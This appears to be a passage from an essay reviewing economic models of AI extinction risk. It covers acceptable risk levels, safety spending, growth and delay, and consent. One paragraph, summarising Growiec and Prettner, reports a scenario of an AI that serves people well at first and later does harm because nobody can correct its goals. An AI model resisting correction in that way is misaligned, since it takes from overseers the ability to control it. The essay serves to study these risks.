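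The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets ū to match the value of a year of life in the United States, about $250,000. That is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. If c is 1 for that person today, their welfare is 6. With γ at 2, ū is then 7, and a tenfold rise in consumption brings welfare to 7 − 1/10 = 6.9. In exchange for that rise, the person should accept an immediate risk of death of at most

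1 − 6 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 13%

The same calculation for other gains gives these limits:

| Consumption compared with today | Highest acceptable risk if γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth justifies at most a one in seven risk of death, because an average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that consumption can provide. Making people a million times richer therefore justifies barely more risk than making them 55 times richer. With γ at 1, welfare has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune justifies almost any risk. Jones finds that result unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1.

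### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

Jones applies the formula to an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year people use it, five times the usual US growth rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of extinction. He made up the risk to illustrate the choice. The planner should keep using the AI as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At first the right-hand side is 1% × 6 = 6%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly compared with further growth, and the planner stops when that value reaches 10.

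With γ at 1, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. With γ at 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2%.

The 33% gamble is also less attractive than a 55-fold gain suggests. Welfare rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected welfare rises only from 6 to 6.7. With γ at 1, if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side starts at 12% and the planner never uses the AI, instead of using it for 40 years. Nobody can measure the danger precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

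### When AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, the planner faces the whole risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. If they survive, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. The AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

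| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than unlimited wealth does, because extra consumption has diminishing returns, while an extra year of life in this model is as good as any other year, apart from discounting. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and the death rate reduces its value by another 1% a year. A future with constant consumption is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of present welfare. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. That alone justifies a 25% risk, most of the 29% in the table.

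So a large risk is much easier to justify for an AI that cures diseases than for one that only makes people richer. But this holds only if people need the dangerous AI to get the cures. Suppose safer, specialised tools could cut the death rate to 0.75%. The future would then be worth 57 years without the dangerous AI, and the gain from 57 to 67 years would justify a risk of about 14% instead of 25%.

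Jones also acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, an option his models leave out. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to the analysis. The original code contained an error, but in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now, and asks how much of its income a society should spend to lower that chance. US government agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

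The answer also depends on how much risk the spending can remove. In his main case, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with randomly chosen values, such as an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. In these simulations, the planner gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the average to 18.4%.

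One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, or roughly two-fifths of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease could have killed about 0.3% of people, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

Spending is worthwhile when the first dollar saves more than a dollar's worth of expected life. Jones's approximate test for this is

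effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk > 1

In the main case, the effectiveness is ½, the period is ten years, and removing the removable risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product of these three numbers is 3, so the society should spend a lot. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%, which would make the product 0.3.

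The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the estimate, because no one has data on how spending a year's GDP would change the risk from AI. Money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, and it would achieve little if safety depended on one of Soares's 25-year problems. The 8.1% is also an average of the best budgets in many hypothetical scenarios. A government must choose one budget without knowing which scenario it is in, and the average may not be the best choice.

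Still, the calculation strongly supports spending much more than companies do now. By the rough estimate in the previous section, Anthropic's safety research uses about $540 million of computing a year. One percent of US GDP is $290 billion, more than 500 times as much.

### A limit of 0.28%

Even the best budget in Jones's main case leaves a 0.67% risk of extinction, which his planner would accept in return for 10% growth. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% growth under an AI that takes over the main economic decisions. The 30% figure is at the top of the historical range for growth in computing power. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, this planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only below 0.28%, and so would reject the 0.67% risk. The limit falls to about 0.001% with γ at 2 and rises to 45%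 with γ at 1.

These results differ from Jones's mainly because they put a much higher value on life. Aversion to risk does not explain the gap, since Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk with γ at 2 and much slower growth. Jones takes the value of life from US data. Growiec and Prettner instead count welfare as zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million for one year of life, more than US agencies assign to all of an average person's remaining years. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

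The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk people would accept for themselves. It may be more defensible as a limit on extinction risk, if extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and concedes that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may reasonably fear a shared risk more than separate individual risks, because extinction would leave no survivors to have children.

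The two analyses also differ on how AI affects other dangers and when its own danger arrives. Growiec and Prettner's main results leave out any fall in ordinary death rates. They accept that such a fall would favour the gamble, but note that AI could help people design deadly pathogens. They also consider an AI that serves people well at first and later does harm because nobody can correct its goals. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, their planner would use the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the yearly danger kept rising as people got richer, the planner would never use the AI.

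Like Jones, they conclude that society spends far too little on safety. Even with γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because with 30% growth people would return to today's living standards in about seven years.

### Can faster growth make people safer?

These calculations mostly assume that a world without advanced AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reject that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They point out that if dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, a society that stops advancing remains exposed to them indefinitely, and they argue that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

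Part of their argument is that faster progress can reduce total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose a society needs 30 years to develop reliable defences against engineered viruses and faces a 0.3% risk of extinction each year until then. Its total risk is about 8.6%. If it advances twice as fast, it needs only 15 years, and the total risk falls to about 4.4%.

As people get richer, they value further consumption less and their own survival more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) finds signs of this in rich countries, where health takes a growing share of research and of total spending, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

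Growiec and Prettner summarise the yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model as

m × C<sup>ε</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that society consumes instead of giving up for safety, and m is the risk when both equal 1. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. In the following example, m is 0.2%, ε is 1, β is 2, and the shares are invented.

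| Output | Share consumed | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.29% |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 0.025% |

The risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth takes this society through the dangerous period in the second row sooner. By the last row, people consume twice as much as they did at the start and face an eighth of the risk.

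2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, takes the paper as support for building faster in fields from online retail to national defence, but the result has conditions. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) found that acceleration typically raises the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself creates enough danger. If a government never bought more safety, its society would face growing risks however rich it became. In the original *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner also says that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

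Haste can also make each new technology more dangerous. Suppose the society with the virus problem must make ten risky advances along the way. At normal speed each has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and at double speed, with less testing, each has a 0.6% chance. The total risk is then about 9.5% at normal speed and 10% at double speed, so the added danger from rushing cancels out the benefit of finishing sooner.

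Rivalry may also matter more than wealth. One reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the model, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat, and would do so no matter how much their citizens consumed. The race between AI companies described earlier raises the same problem, since richer companies do not necessarily face weaker competition.

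Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument applies to all technologies accelerating together, which is its most important condition for commercial AI investment. Money spent on frontier models speeds up one technology, perhaps the most dangerous one. That spending could still lower total risk if AI soon produced better defences against viruses or other AI, but the general case for growth does not establish that it would.

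### The deaths that delay causes

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people who want to delay superintelligence must take these deaths into account, because superintelligence might prevent most of them. He compares developing it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the patient will die without it.

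Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. For a risk x of immediate death, building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. With a much smaller gain, from 40 years to 60, the limit is still 33%.

These limits compare building superintelligence now with never building it. If it can be delayed while safety improves, Bostrom finds that the best wait is usually less than ten years, and often zero. The best wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best wait, because centuries of extra life count for less. Giving priority to the worst off shortens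 it. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favors building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on how many people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, which is worthwhile if fewer than about 2.4% of people die in that year. With a constant death rate, as in Bostrom's model, an average of 40 remaining years means 2.5% die each year, so people should go ahead immediately. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile for ten years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7%.

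Even on Bostrom's own terms, the case for haste is weaker than the 97% figure suggests. But he is right that delay would harm people, including those too ill to wait ten years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and might gain centuries of life himself, calls the position he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue for this view as the correct one. His earlier work showed that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

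Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. For the roughly 8 billion people alive now, this saves 8 million lives on average, far fewer than the 62 million who die during the year. If another 100 billion people will live later unless humanity goes extinct, the same delay saves about 108 million lives on average and becomes worthwhile. Some estimates of the future population are many thousands of times larger. With those estimates, tiny changes in risk outweigh everything else, and the problem of fanaticism returns.

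Clancy's study of scientific progress shows how much can depend on this choice. The main danger in the study is that better biology will let terrorists design deadly viruses. In a forecasting tournament, subject experts' estimates implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the risk implied by the estimates of superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records. One version of Clancy's model implies that society should not speed up science if the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, it implies that society should speed up science unless the future is worth vastly more than that.

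Placing a high value on the future favours waiting if people can build AI safely later, although one of Jones's results appears to show the opposite. When his planner discounts the future less, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, because every later generation also benefits from longer lives. Without the medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. But the 90% figure compares using AI now with never using it. If people can build it safely 20 years later, nearly all future generations still get the longer lives. A high value on the future therefore favours taking the risk only if waiting would mean losing those benefits permanently.

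### Who takes the risk and who gains

A planner who adds up everyone's welfare can accept the gamble without anyone's consent, but people would disagree about it even if they agreed on the facts. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, someone with average US consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. The acceptable risk also depends on age. If AI offered 20 extra years of life, the highest acceptable risk under Bostrom's formula would be 71% for a person with eight years left to live and 22% for a child with 70.

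These limits also assume that everyone shares in the gains. In the earlier example where AI doubled output but workers still received 60 units, a worker gains no consumption and should accept no added risk unless AI also brings better medicine. The owners of capital, whose income more than triples, might accept considerable risk. Averaging the two groups can make a gamble look worthwhile even when most people would be worse off.

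Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low fear of existential risk, and that rivalry may push them to take even more risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, companies race to build human-level AI even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

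Compensation could answer part of the objection. Taxes on AI profits could pay workers who lose income, and cheap access to new medicines would spread the largest benefit in Jones's model. But nobody can compensate the victims of extinction afterwards, or ever compensate the people it would prevent from being born. Paying everyone alive today in advance for a 1% risk, at the US value of $100,000 per person, would cost about $800 trillion, or roughly seven years of the world's output. Many people in poor countries would accept less, but only because they need the money more, which is a troubling reason to expose them to danger.

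Requiring everyone's consent would not work either. One person could block any new technology, and patients who would gladly accept the risk have not consented to a delay. Since going ahead and delaying both put some people at risk against their will, a fair way to decide matters more than unanimity.

Democratic approval is the most plausible such procedure. Citizens already accept shared risks, such as those of nuclear power, from governments they can question and replace. But Americans are about 4% of the people an AI catastrophe could kill, so a vote in the United States could not authorise the risk for everyone else. An international agreement would represent many more people, though those in dictatorships would still have little say and future generations would have none. Voters also could not reverse an extinction at the next election, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority.

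Voters or their representatives could approve a limit on the risk instead of approving particular AI systems. If today's systems are as safe as the companies believe, a limit of one in 1,000 a year would let them keep selling most of their current products. To enforce the limit, regulators would need to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 100, and no existing test of a frontier model can do that.
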